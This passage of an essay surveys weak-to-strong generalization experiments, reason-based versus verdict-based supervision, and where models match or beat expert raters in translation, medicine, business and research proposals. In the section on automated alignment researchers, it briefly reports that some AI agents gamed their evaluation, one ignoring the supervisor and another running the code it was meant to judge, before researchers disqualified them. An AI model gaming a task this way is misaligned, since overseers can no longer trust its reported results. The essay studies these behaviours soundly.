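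Learning from reasons also has an advantage over learning from verdicts when a model needs to combine knowledge. Suppose one annotator often notes how many subgroups a trial tested, and another often objects that many tests will produce some false positives. Neither has ever criticised a trial for uncorrected subgroup tests, but a model that learned both habits could do so. A model trained only on their verdicts would have to guess which considerations had led to them. Abreu and colleagues' result with the intermediate fact suggests that spelling out such steps can help a good deal, though questions about fictional towns are very different from reviews of drug trials. If no annotator mentions either consideration, the model can find the error only with knowledge from elsewhere.

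Tacit knowledge is a reason to train on people's verdicts rather than their stated reasons. A statistician may distrust a summary before she can say what is wrong with it, and choose the other one while citing only a minor flaw. Her verdict reflects more of what she knows than her reasons do. Outcome supervision can pass on that knowledge because it leaves the model free to find whatever explains her choices. Under the rationale reward and RM-NLHF, a model that works out what bothered her and says only that gets a lower reward than one that repeats her minor complaint.

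## What do weak-to-strong experiments show?

Weak-to-strong experiments train a large language model on a weaker supervisor's labels and measure how much of its earlier knowledge it still uses. The model has already been trained on a great deal of text, so it may contain knowledge its overseer lacks. A formula fitted to a psychologist's ratings has no such knowledge, so it can improve on her ratings only by dropping her errors.

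### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced these experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). To study how people could supervise models far more capable than themselves, they had small language models supervise large ones. The models were all from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest.

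For each task, they trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. This model was the weak supervisor. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do, which gave them a ceiling. Performance gap recovered compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

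One of the smaller experiments used image recognition. The supervisor, an old image classifier called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. A much better vision model reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels, so it recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own ceiling, a PGR of 0.42. Another student reached 63.7% with correct labels and 60.7% with AlexNet's, a PGR of 0.58. The second student recovered more of its gap but was less accurate, so PGR measures how well the supervision worked and is a poor guide to how good the student is.

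The main experiments covered three kinds of task.

| Task | What counts as correct | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | The benchmark's label | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps in size |
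| Comparisons of ChatGPT's answers | The answer people preferred | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

Training on a supervisor's labels doesn't strictly limit a model to the supervisor's level, since students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. But on chess puzzles, students with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model with no puzzle training, so a model can lose ability by learning from a supervisor it outperforms.

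The result for ChatGPT comparisons matters most here, because reward models learn from those comparisons. Burns and colleagues list the gap between this task and the language benchmarks as an open question. PGR rose by 0.1 to 0.2 when they first trained the student to predict the text of both good and bad answers, without labels showing which ones people preferred. With that change and training stopped at the best moment, PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4. However, finding the best moment required the correct labels, so a real overseer could not have done it.

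On the language benchmarks, a different change had a much larger effect. Burns and colleagues trained the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer, with up to 75% of the weight on its own answer. Suppose the supervisor gives answer A a probability of 90%, but the student leans towards B. The student's training target for A is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0, or about 23%, so training strengthens its preference for B even though the supervisor was confident in A. For the largest gap between supervisor and student, this method raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but it made results slightly worse for smaller students.

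### Which errors the student copies

Burns and colleagues also measured how often students repeated their supervisors' mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. A perfect student would agree with it 70% of the time. A student that repeats 95% of the supervisor's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones is right on 78.5% of the questions and agrees with the supervisor on 84.5%, so it outperforms the supervisor while copying most of its errors. The real students showed this pattern on all three kinds of task, with agreement often well above the supervisor's accuracy.

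The student copied the supervisor more closely as training went on. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the first pass through the data was complete. With unlimited data, ordinary training should in theory produce a perfect copy of the supervisor and a PGR of zero.

Larger students copied fewer of the weak supervisor's errors, although they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging, but it may depend on the type of error, so Burns and colleagues ran tests in which they controlled the errors.

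In one test on science questions, the supervisor used only some of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly. The student improved very little on its supervisor. When random errors replaced the supervisor's errors at the same rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When random errors were added to the supervisor's predictable ones, the student removed the random errors and ended up close to the supervisor's original accuracy. Whether a majority vote helps depends on the same difference between independent and shared errors.

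The most extreme test put the supervisor's opinion into every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct." The student could imitate the supervisor just by repeating that opinion. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. PGR for the method that gives weight to the student's own answers fell from around 0.8 to 0.046.

Even a student that copies errors may keep the knowledge it needs to avoid them. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a simple classifier to predict the right answer from a model's internal activity. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model had trained on weak labels. It was also more accurate than the answers students gave after such training. Training on faulty labels had therefore made the right answer easier to find inside the model, but finding it still required correct labels.

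### Why reasons could make this worse

Burns and colleagues used labels without written reasons, but their tests suggest that such reasons could do harm by making an overseer's errors easier to predict.

Suppose an annotator prefers answers that cite sources, even when the sources are invented. If the student sees only her verdicts, it may treat her mistakes as noise, because this habit is hard to separate from other differences between the answers, such as length, tone and accuracy. If she also writes "B cites its sources" each time, the student can learn the habit from far fewer examples, and a reward for matching her reasons gives it a direct incentive to do so. Written reasons also make her omissions clearer. A wrong verdict on a drug-trial summary could have many causes, but thousands of critiques that never mention subgroup tests show the student that annotators don't look for them.

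An annotator's reasons can also expose her errors. If she says she rejected a summary because it gives the wrong dose, a student that can read the trial report can check the dose. If the dose is right, her verdict deserves less weight, which the student could not have learned from the verdict alone. A training method could use her reasons as evidence about which labels to trust. The matching scores instead reward the student for repeating the false reason.

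The test that includes the supervisor's opinion in the question probably overstates the danger, because a reward model trained on rationales doesn't see the annotator's reasons when it judges a new pair of answers. It has to predict them, and it will often fail.

### When disagreement with the supervisor helps

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a theoretical paper from 2024, explains how a student can improve on labels it was trained to fit. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves a bound that later work has extended. In its general form:

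student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + residual

Misfit is how much the student still disagrees with the supervisor after training. In the simplest version, all these quantities are averages of squared differences. Suppose a supervisor's ratings of summary quality have an error of 10. If the misfit is 4 and the residual is zero, the student's error is at most 6.

This works because a student can only learn certain patterns. If the truth is one of them, the supervisor's error has a part that the student can reproduce, with a size of 6 in this example, and a part that it can't, with a size of 4. In training, the student learns only the first part, so the misfit is the size of the second.

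Disagreeing with the supervisor doesn't by itself make a student more accurate. A student that copied the supervisor's ratings and added random noise of size 4 would have a misfit of 4 but an error of 14, so the residual would have to be at least 8. The bound is informative only when something keeps the residual small.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result from numerical ratings to classification. Its main theorem requires that any blend of two rules the student can learn is also learnable, which is often false for neural networks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement and shows that the residual disappears when the student matches the average of all the supervisors that could have led to it, rather than the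 one that supplied its labels. The paper proves that a large enough student approaches this average in one simple kind of regression. In this theory, students also benefit from making confident predictions, which is consistent with the success of giving weight to the student's own answers.

If training removed all disagreement between the student and its supervisor, the student would have exactly the supervisor's error. Rationale supervision is meant to remove more kinds of disagreement than outcome supervision does. Whether that makes the student worse depends on which disagreements it removes. If the student disagreed because it had relied on emoji or length, losing the disagreement is an improvement. The bound applies to ratings and probabilities, though, and nobody has proved a version for written critiques.

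Supervisors with the same amount of error can also produce students with very different amounts. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers could arise if the supervisor has one error of size 4 and another of size 1, and the student has an unavoidable error of 2. If the student can reproduce only the small error, its total is 3. If it can reproduce only the large one, its total is 6, which is worse than its supervisor's. So an annotator's usefulness as a source of training data depends on both her accuracy and whether the student can learn her mistakes.

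### What the supervisor never looks at

The subgroup error differs because the annotator never takes subgroups into account. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *What Makes a Strong Model?* using linear regression, where each model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Suppose a summary's true quality is 4 times a score for the dose plus 3 times a score for the subgroup analysis, and the two scores are independent, each with a variance of 1. The supervisor sees only the dose, so its ratings contain no information about subgroups. A student trained on those ratings learns a weight of 4 for the dose and 0 for subgroups. That leaves a mean squared error of 9, even with unlimited labels, although the student could have used both features.

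Noise in the supervisor's ratings is much less of a problem. Wu and colleagues prove that when the supervisor has all the features that matter, a student with enough labels will have a lower error than its supervisor, because the student filters out much of the noise.

Wu and colleagues' student starts with every weight at zero, so it has no knowledge of subgroups before training. A language model trained on statistics textbooks does have such knowledge, and the hope behind weak-to-strong generalization is that training will bring it out. Burns and colleagues write that the supervisor only needs to get the student to use what it already knows, not teach it anything new. But Wu and colleagues' result shows that the labels themselves provide no reason to count the subgroup error, so training on them can at best leave that knowledge intact.

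The amount of supervision also matters. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a student that fits its supervisor's labels exactly and has no more capacity than the supervisor. The student can still outperform the supervisor, but only when the number of labels falls within certain limits. With too few, it doesn't learn enough, and with too many, it can learn the supervisor's noise. The paper points to similar behaviour in language-model experiments, where adding more labels from a weaker model eventually removed the student's advantage. Four written reasons reveal more about an annotator than one verdict does, so training on reasons might reach the harmful range with fewer comparisons. This is a guess based on simple models, and an experiment could easily prove it wrong.

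### AI agents looking for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a large jump in performance gap recovered (PGR) on chat comparisons. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the full account in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They used a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a student with 4 billion. The comparisons came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the tests also included questions from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

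Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing results as they went. After 800 combined hours and about $18,000, they reached 0.97, which means the student was almost as good as if it had trained on correct labels.

Several of the successful methods copied the supervisor less. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searched without labels for a pattern in the student's internal activity that separated better answers from worse ones. It then used the weak labels to decide which end of the pattern meant "better" and trained mainly on examples where the pattern and the labels agreed. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely each weak label was to be wrong and used the student's own prediction when the label looked unreliable. A third, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the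 examples whose labels best fitted how the student already grouped similar cases.

The best method also worked on two tasks the agents hadn't used to develop it, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The next best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, where the student knew much less. This weakness is predictable, since trusting the student more helps only when the student has relevant knowledge.

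In Wen and colleagues' test on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the method that had scored 0.78 raised performance by only 0.5 points, which is within the margin of error. They suspect they didn't draw out the model's own preferences well enough, because they had asked it only for a one-word choice between two answers.

The agents also relied on feedback that a real overseer might lack. They never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR score computed from those labels. An overseer whose model outperforms every available expert would have no such score. Some agents exploited the setup more directly. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and ignored the supervisor altogether, and another ran the code it was supposed to judge. Wen and colleagues caught and disqualified these entries. The score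 of 0.97 therefore shows that a weak supervisor's labels and a student's own knowledge can together be almost enough, but not that an overseer could find the right way to combine them without knowing the answers.

*Trust Functions* (2026) approaches the same problem from the supervisor's side. It uses the supervisor's internal activity to predict which of its labels are correct, trains the student on those, and then uses the student to supervise a still larger model. Researchers can't read a human annotator's internal activity this way, but they can ask how sure she is. Burns and colleagues tried something similar by keeping only the labels their supervisors were most confident in. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate and stopped helping at around 70 to 80%.

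Some correct labels may be needed to tell whether learning from a supervisor helps. Li and Cai construct two situations that look identical to anyone who has only the supervisors' labels and the students trained on them. Learning from a particular supervisor reduces the error by 3 in one situation and increases it by 1 in the other. A few labels from someone who knows the answers can distinguish the two situations, while no amount of unlabelled data can. Li and Cai show that the number of labels needed depends on how much the supervisors leave unresolved, so it may be small even when the student is very complex.

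### Learning from cases people can judge

People can correctly label cases they understand. Researchers call it easy-to-hard generalization when a model trained on those labels also labels harder cases well. Its overseers then don't have to judge the harder cases themselves.

Burns and colleagues trained models on the correct first moves for easy chess puzzles. The models improved on puzzles overall, often including ones somewhat harder than those they had trained on. On the hardest puzzles, rated 2000 or more, they did no better than untrained models and sometimes slightly worse. All the training labels were correct, so label errors can't explain this failure.

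*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had better results with mathematics. Its reward models learned from human supervision of solution steps for problems at the three lowest of five difficulty levels, then scored solutions to harder problems. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on those scores reached 34.0% on MATH500, a standard test. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% by generating 1,024 solutions to each problem and using the reward model to help choose among them. MATH500 also includes easy problems, so these figures don't isolate performance on the hard ones.

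The chess models had to find the right move, whereas these reward models only had to recognise good work. That may be why easy examples helped more in mathematics, although the two subjects differ in many other ways. The mathematics result is more relevant to rationale supervision. It suggests that annotators could criticise answers they understand well and leave the reward model to apply the same checks to harder ones.

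Generalization from easy to hard problems may not extend to faults that annotators never notice at any level of difficulty. A hard maths problem mostly needs the same kinds of steps as an easier one, only more of them. But if annotators check doses and durations in simple summaries and never check subgroup tests in any summary, a model trained on their critiques has no easy examples of the subgroup error to learn from.

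### Supervising with reasons or critiques

Most weak-to-strong experiments give the student labels. A few use reasoning or critiques, but none directly compares a student trained on a weak supervisor's labels with one trained on the same labels plus the supervisor's reasons.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) comes closest to addressing this question, though it concerns models that solve maths problems rather than models that judge answers. When the weak supervisor wrote out its reasoning, it was right 74.8% of the time, and the student trained on its solutions reached 75.2%. When the supervisor gave only answers, the figures were 14.6% and 13.6%. The paper concludes that reasoning helps the student learn. But the supervisor was about 60 points better when it reasoned, so the student trained on its reasoning also learned from far more correct answers.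 A fair test would hold the number of correct answers constant and change only whether they came with reasoning. The student trained on reasoning also beat its supervisor by only 0.4 points.

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) reports larger benefits from long reasoning. Strong models trained on step-by-step solutions by much weaker ones improved substantially at reasoning. The students may have learned to work through problems at length, and then done so better than their supervisors. That would count in favour of rationale supervision, since a model can benefit from learning to check its work even if its supervisor checks badly.

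In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer questions, a weak model criticise the answers, and the strong model revise them. They then trained the strong model to answer as it would have if it had seen the critique. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% during training. On difficult science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

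This experiment can't show whether critiques are better than labels. Jin and colleagues trained only on critiques that led to a correct revised answer, and checking that required knowing the answers. They also didn't train a student on the weak model's labels for comparison.

Some of the benefit may come from revising alone. In an earlier test without training, Jin and colleagues gave the strong model 16 attempts at each question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. They also tried deliberately bad critiques, choosing where possible ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

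| Method | IFEval | Difficult science questions |
|---|---|---|
| No critique, no revision | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| Weak model's critiques | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Deliberately bad critiques | 88.0% | 83.3% |

On IFEval, bad critiques gave most of the benefit of ordinary ones, so the critiques' content seems to have mattered little there. Bad critiques gave no benefit on the science questions, which suggests that content mattered more for those.

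In Wen and colleagues' study, two researchers tuned several methods by hand. In one, the strong student learned to write critiques that helped the weak supervisor judge. Most of the hand-tuned methods, which also included training on weak labels, had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of around 0.2. Debate resembles the critique method in that a weak judge's decisions train stronger debaters.

### How far a small model can stand in for a person

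Burns and colleagues name two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. The first is that language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and are likely to become very good at predicting what people will say. The student models in the experiments had no comparable experience of their supervisors' errors, which may be why larger students copied fewer of them. With a human overseer, greater size could instead make imitation easier. This concern is especially strong for rationales, because language models learn to predict written human opinions in pretraining.

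The other reason is that the students had probably read human answers to many of the test questions, or to similar ones, so their extra knowledge was ordinary human knowledge that the small supervisor lacked. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to elicit from a model. The image experiment partly addresses this worry, because its students had learned from unlabeled pictures and still recovered about half the gap.

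In other respects small models may be worse overseers than people. The supervisors in these experiments labelled each example once, whereas a human annotator can look things up, spend longer on a difficult case or admit that she doesn't know. She may also recognise the subgroup error if someone points it out, which a model with half a billion parameters probably won't. The small models had trained on correct labels and erred because they lacked ability. People may also err because they prefer an answer that is well formatted or agrees with them.

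Like benchmarks based on people's preferences, the ChatGPT comparisons couldn't show that the student judged better than people did, even with a PGR of 1. Burns and colleagues suggest bringing real people into the experiment by having eight- or nine-year-olds label the data for a strong model, then comparing the result with what adults already know to be right.

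## How much does the annotator's expertise matter, and where have models passed it?

A model can outperform a crowd worker and still do much worse than a specialist. Developers can then postpone the problem of weak overseers by hiring better ones. Machine translation was among the first fields to test this, because by 2018 ordinary raters had trouble telling machine translations from human ones. That year, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed human parity for Chinese-to-English news translation. Other researchers re-examined the claim with professional translators, who could tell the two apart where crowd workers could not.

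### Crowd workers and professional translators

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared several kinds of raters on the same translations. They used news articles from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition, with 1,418 short passages translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. For each language pair, they chose ten sets of translations, including three by human translators for German and two for English.

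The ranking WMT had already published came from crowd workers for English, who compared each translation with a human one, and from a mix of researchers and translators for German. Freitag and colleagues added three sets of ratings, all by raters who could see the whole document. Crowd workers scored each passage from 0 to 6, and so did six professional translators. Six other professionals marked every error they found, up to five per passage. A major error, such as a wrong meaning, counted for 5 points and most minor errors for 1, so a passage with one mistranslation and one awkward phrase would score 6. Freitag and colleagues treated these error lists as the standard.

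The table shows where some of the English translations ranked.

| Translation from Chinese | Published WMT ranking | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, error lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not ranked | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 (last) | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Ten translations make 45 pairs. The crowd ordered 27 of these the same way as the error lists, and guessing would match about half. The professionals who used the same 0–6 scale matched the error lists on 44 pairs and scored the other as a tie. Some of the difference is noise, since the professionals gave three ratings per passage and the crowd gave one.

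The German results are less one-sided. The crowd workers put 41 of the 45 pairs in the same order as the error lists, while the researchers and translators behind the published ranking matched on 29. The researchers and translators had rated fewer than half the passages, and different documents for different systems. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable German ranking needs about 950 error-list ratings per system, and WMT had roughly 670 ratings of a simpler kind. Using professional raters therefore doesn't help much if the sample is too small.

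The German crowd got the order mostly right but greatly understated the differences. It rated the best human translation 0.20 points above the best machine translation, while professionals using the same scale put the gap at 1.21 points.

Crowd workers also seem to have had a bias that more ratings wouldn't remove. One of the German human translations was an existing translation that linguists had reworded as much as they could without changing its meaning. The professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, while the crowd ranked it fifth and the published ranking put it last. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. If many raters share this preference, averaging their scores preserves it, and a reward model trained to give their reasons would learn to object to free translations.

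The study's two groups of professionals ranked the systems almost identically, though one group gave only scores and the other had to point to specific errors. The crowd workers also gave scores, but their ranking was different. So who the raters were affected the ranking much more than whether they had to justify their judgments. Asking crowd workers for reasons probably wouldn't have made up for what they didn't know. On individual passages, however, the two groups of professionals agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Reward models learn from individual comparisons, so reasons could still be useful for training them.

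### Metrics that outperform the raters

Developers often score translations with automatic metrics, most of which measure how closely a translation resembles a human reference. Freitag and colleagues found that almost all the metrics they checked agreed with the error lists better than the published human ratings did. Some of these metrics are trained on human ratings from earlier years, so this may be another case of a model outperforming the people it imitates.

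The metrics were good only at comparing machines with each other. Their rankings of the German systems had an average correlation of 0.64 with the professionals' ranking, but this fell to 0.12 when Freitag and colleagues added the human translations. For English it fell from 0.44 to 0.16. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations, but the metrics mostly failed to rank them higher.

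This resembles the problem with matching scores. A metric gives a good translation a lower score when its wording differs from the reference, much as a matching score can be lower for a critique that makes a valid point the annotator didn't make. Resemblance to the reference is a fair guide to quality while machine translations are clearly worse than the reference, but it becomes a poor one as they approach the reference's quality. When the reference contains a mistake, a translation that repeats it looks more like the reference than one that gets the passage right, so the metric can reward the mistake. The better of the two English human translations lost 2.71 points per passage to major errors, or roughly one major error every two passages.

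Machine translation systems were already ahead of people in some respects in 2020. When translating from Chinese, they lost fewer points for omissions (0.51 per passage against 0.65) but almost twice as many for mistranslation (3.22 against 1.69). An overall comparison hides this difference. A person may therefore give better critiques of meaning than a model but worse critiques of completeness, even on the same passage.

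More recent results also depend on the details of the task. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) tested a small translation metric from 2022 on pairs of translations that people had rated similarly. For English to Chinese, the metric picked the translation people rated higher 86% of the time, compared with 80% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. For Chinese to English, the metric did so only 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. Much stronger general models have appeared since GPT-4o, but the result shows that which model judges better can depend on the direction of translation.

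Gehrmann also had language models decide whether a summary was supported by its source article. The best model matched the human label 73.9% of the time, about as often as two human raters agree on this test. Two of the strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other 89% of the time. Either the models are more consistent than people, or they make the same mistakes. We can't tell which from the human labels, because once a model agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, the remaining disagreements could be the model's errors or the raters'.

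### Medicine: writing an answer and judging one

In medicine, models have caught up with experts on some parts of the work sooner than on others. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) grades answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. OpenAI also asked physicians to write ideal answers, using models' answers as a starting point. The physicians could improve on answers from September 2024 models, but not on those from April 2025 models.

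This evidence from HealthBench is about writing long replies to strangers, which is a small part of most doctors' work. The physicians could still say what a good answer should contain, since the test depends on their criteria. Someone can know that an answer about chest pain must mention when to call an ambulance without being able to write a better answer than the model's. But a model gets no credit for a valid point missing from the criteria, so HealthBench can show little more than that models write as well as physicians by the physicians' own standards.

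Judging medical answers is a separate skill. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) measured it on five clinical tasks by comparing how often two physicians gave a response the same score with how often a model matched the physicians' score. The table shows the best of three leading models on each task.

| Task | Agreement between physicians | Best model's agreement with physicians |
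|---|---|---|
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| NEJM Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Grey Matters management cases | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The models do better than physicians on the three tasks where physicians agree with each other least, and worse on the two where they agree most. Part of the reason may be consistency, which was also the advantage Goldberg's formulas had over psychologists. A model that always gives the most common judgment can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other, even if it has no knowledge they lack. This advantage is largest where people are inconsistent and disappears where they already agree.

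The table also makes the models look better by showing only the best one for each task. Gemini reached 68% on the landmark cases, but Claude and GPT-5 reached only 28% and 30%. A hospital choosing one model in advance could have chosen badly, and it would have needed physicians' scores to find out.

Buckley and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on physicians' scores for only 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points and matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians on three of the five tasks. For the landmark cases, training on 93 scored responses to two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. Showing the same model a few scored examples in its prompt was much less reliable, and on one task it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%.

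A grading model that learns from experts can pick up their weaknesses along with their standards, and so grade other models too leniently. In a separate experiment, Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first few words of each case and had the trained model score its answers. GPT-5 "solved" 42% of the journal's cases from 50 tokens or fewer (about 40 words) when it got credit for naming the right diagnosis anywhere in a list of ten, and 12% when only its top choice counted. They suggest that the scoring rules used in earlier studies may reward good guesses over clinical reasoning. They also attribute one doubtful high score to leniency that the trained model may have picked up from the physicians.

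### Executive decisions

Business experts appear to be much further ahead of models. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts wrote 413 questions based on real cases from their careers in Europe, each with a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should cover. Two experts graded every answer without knowing who or what had written it. A question counted as solved if the answer met 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on general quality. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions. On a subset of 33 questions, expert-written answers succeeded 92.4% of the time.

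That gap is probably too large, for two reasons. First, the experts who wrote the ideal answers had also written the questions and checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. Second, before a question could enter the test, its author had to keep rewriting it or its checklist until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. Arnal and colleagues had no similar filter for questions that people found hard, so the test's design favours people.

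The experts' lead in general quality was small. Their answers averaged 4.33 out of 5, and Fable 5 averaged 4.15 on 32 of the questions that had expert answers. When graders ranked the answers by preference, they put the expert's above all six models' 74% of the time, compared with about 14% if all seven had been equally good. These rankings are better evidence than the solve rate, because a grader can prefer an answer for reasons that aren't on the checklist. The experts seem to be ahead, but the size of their lead depends on the measure, from about a fifth of a point in quality to 35 percentage points in questions solved.

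Experts often add knowledge that the question leaves out. Arnal and colleagues, for example, note that a personnel decision in Germany may need a step involving the works council, which represents employees. A model trained on many texts about works councils may still omit this step, while someone who has had a restructuring held up by a works council is unlikely to forget it.

The same experts had no such lead as judges. Arnal and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, grade the answers, and its rankings agreed more closely with individual experts' rankings (rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.51) than the experts' rankings did with each other (0.34 to 0.43). Arnal and colleagues consider this an artefact of the AI judge exaggerating the differences between models. It gave Fable 5 an average of 4.54 where the experts gave 4.14, and Mistral Large 2.72 where they gave 3.04. But stretching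 a scale doesn't change the order of the answers, so the exaggeration can't be the whole explanation. Greater consistency may again be part of it. Their objection is stronger for rationale supervision, where the size of a fault matters as well as the order of the answers.

### Proposals whose worth nobody has measured

Research proposals are even harder to judge, because nobody knows yet which will work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. By an estimate based on other researchers' scores, human experts would choose the preferred proposal 77% of the time.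 The best model, Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time. Most of the others were close to chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

The 77% applies only to pairs on which experts were likely to agree. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. Before discussion or filtering, researchers who scored the same proposals agreed on only 53% of preferences, barely above the 50% expected by chance. So most of these proposals had no expert consensus against which to judge a model.

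Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Guessing would have got half of them right. Researchers and models were both instructed not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models dwelt on it anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 percentage points. So at least part of the experts' lead comes from an error that might be easy to correct.

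Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some models and not others. Baig and colleagues found from the models' explanations that the models often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked. In those cases the models were predicting the annotator, like the human simulator in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", instead of judging the proposal.

A reader commenting on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that the models used little computation and could not search the web. The schedule supports the ten-minute estimate. Fable 5 was the only model to improve consistently with more reasoning, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

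The bigger difficulty is that the right answers in TASTE are opinions, so a model that correctly expected an unpopular proposal to succeed would lose a point. Where researchers can measure results, the ranking of people and models can reverse. In a study by Anthropic, AI agents developed methods to reduce ten well-defined failures in language models, and benchmarks measured how well each method worked. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, given up to eight hours for the same task, produced methods that did worse than the agents' best ones. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't help.

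Both results can be right. A model designing a method to beat a benchmark gets many chances to try something, see the score and try again, but it gets no such feedback when choosing which problem deserves a benchmark. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found the same division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

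*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers researchers published in 2026, so it did not rely on opinion alone. In blind expert reviews, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers on presentation and fell furthest behind on expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst.

That last result complicates the case for points that no human has made. In Kim and colleagues' study of peer review, scientists judged most of the AI criticisms that no person had made to be correct. But when models proposed research, the ideas that no human shared were mostly poor. Checking a criticism against a paper is much easier than finding out whether an idea will work, so models have had more opportunity to learn to make correct criticisms, and reviewers are more likely to recognise them. Reviewers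 may have undervalued some unusual ideas, but there is little sign yet that models have proposed many good ones that people overlooked.

A high benchmark score can be misleading even for ordinary professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two of them lead its index of model capabilities.

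### Whose reasons should developers collect?

For most training data, the annotator needs to understand the particular answers she is judging, and this gets harder as models improve. Crowd workers could rank poor translations because the errors were obvious, but they became unreliable when spotting the remaining errors required a good knowledge of both languages. The same is likely to happen with chatbot answers. HelpSteer3's annotators were judging models from 2024, and critiques from people with the same qualifications may be less useful for answers from current models.

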